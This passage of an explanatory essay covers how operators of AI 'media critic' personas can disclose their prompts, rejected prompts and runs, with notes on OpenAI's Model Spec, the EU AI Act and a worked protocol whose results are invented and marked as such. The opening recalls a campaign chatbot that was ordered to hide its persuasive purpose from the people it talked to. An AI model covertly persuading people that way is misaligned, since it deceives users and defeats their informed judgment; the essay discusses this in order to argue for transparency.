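Disclosure may protect a media critic's readers less than it protected the people who talked to the campaign's chatbot. The notice told those people the chatbot's purpose, its method and that it had been ordered to conceal the purpose, and the experiment can't show which of these made them wary. The prompt "You are a conservative media critic" is much less alarming than an instruction to hide something. The chatbot also kept half of its persuasive effect despite the notice, so disclosing the method in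 full doesn't make a bad verdict harmless.

### What a reader needs to see

The first sentence of the verdict should name the persona, as in "A model told to read as a conservative found…". The rest of the disclosure can go on a linked page, since few people will read it, but those who want to challenge the verdict will need it.

| What to publish | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The full instruction and question, word for word | Whether the wording assumed that the article was biased |
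| The exact text that the model received | Whether the model saw the outlet's name, and whether anything was missing |
| The model's name and version, and the date | Whether a later model gives the same verdict |
| The number of runs and of wordings | Whether the verdict could be a matter of chance |
| The spread of ratings, not only the average | Whether the critic contradicted itself |
| Every rejected prompt, with its results and the reason for dropping it | Whether the operator kept searching until the wanted answer appeared |
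| Any comparison with human readers or reviewers | Whether the persona resembles the people it stands for |

Rejected prompts are the easiest item to leave out of a disclosure and the hardest for an outsider to discover. An operator who tried 14 prompts and published one can mislead readers even while describing that prompt truthfully. A log that records each prompt automatically, before its result appears, gives better protection than a list drawn up afterwards. Publishing the analysis plan in advance, as Feroz and Kunst did, gives even more protection.

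A newspaper that knows the critic's exact instruction could write articles to satisfy it, for instance by adding a token quotation from each side, and a company may regard its prompt as a trade secret. Either concern could justify delaying publication of the instruction or showing it only to an independent auditor. But if nobody outside the company can see it, readers have to trust the critic without evidence. An auditor would be useful even when the operator publishes everything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the company running a chatbot can misreport its purpose, and they argue for binding, auditable disclosures.

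### What developers and governments require

OpenAI lets operators and users give its models a point of view, under rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so that the change is visible.

Whoever writes a political persona into a critic's instructions can see it, but readers of its verdict usually cannot. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover a critic that a newspaper or a campaign group builds on an OpenAI model.

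OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the five values that now organise the document. Honesty and transparency are among them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), which also reports that developers still direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". An operator can therefore probably still assign a political persona. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so.

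Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The rule would apply to a critic that discusses articles with readers. But this kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, run in the week before the rule took effect. They suggest the EU's law on political advertising as a better model. It doesn't cover chatbots, but it requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose those people.

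### A protocol for the rent item

Suppose an operator wants to publish a verdict on the rent item, which appeared in the fictional Eastside Patriot.

1. **Decide what to claim.** The operator will report whether the item meets written criteria and what opposed critics would object to. One item can't support a claim about the whole newspaper.
2. **Write the codebook.** One rule is that each side of a dispute should have a direct quotation, and that a paraphrase doesn't count. Two people with opposed politics try the rules on 30 other articles and fix any unclear wording.
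3. **Write the critics.** The operator describes five conservatives and five progressives in the same form and at the same length, and writes five versions of "You are a media critic" for the baseline.
4. **Set the limits in advance.** Before any run, the operator records the model version, the rating scale and the smallest gap worth reporting, and starts a log of every prompt.
5. **Run the critics.** Each one judges the item 20 times without names, in fresh conversations, and then again with the names restored.
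6. **Ask people.** Reviewers from the left, centre and right apply the codebook before they see any output. On a separate set of articles, the operator compares the critics' ratings with those of real conservatives and progressives.
7. **Check every objection against the article.** False ones go into the log and stay out of the verdict.
8. **Invite a reply.** The newspaper may know something that no critic could find in the text.
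9. **Publish the verdict with the log.** The operator corrects mistakes openly and repeats the tests when the model changes.

The published verdict, with invented results, might read:

> **Rent cap item, Eastside Patriot**
>
> This item fails our rule on quotations because it quotes a tenant directly but none of the property owners. Three reviewers, from the left, centre and right, reached this conclusion before they saw any AI output. The item does report that the owners oppose the cap and may sue. We also told an AI model to read the item as a conservative and as a progressive. The conservative critics objected that it gives none of the owners' reasons, and the progressive critics that it doesn't say how far rents had risen. Both omissions are real. We left out a false complaint that the paper had ignored the owners. On a scale from −5 (biased to the left) to 5 (biased to the right), the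 conservative critics gave the item −1.5 on average, the progressive critics −1.0 and the model without a political persona −1.1. Single ratings ran from −3 to 1. The true gap between the two camps could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1, so we can't say that they differ. In our tests on other articles, the conservative critics greatly overstated how many real conservatives would complain, so these ratings don't predict how readers will react. We used the 1 December 2026 version of the model, with 100 runs for each camp and 100 without a political persona. We hid the names, and restoring them changed no average by more than 0.2. We dropped two earlier prompts because the model often failed to give a rating. Our log contains every prompt and result, including those two. The Eastside Patriot replied that it had asked the Property Owners' Association for an interview but received only a one-line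 statement.
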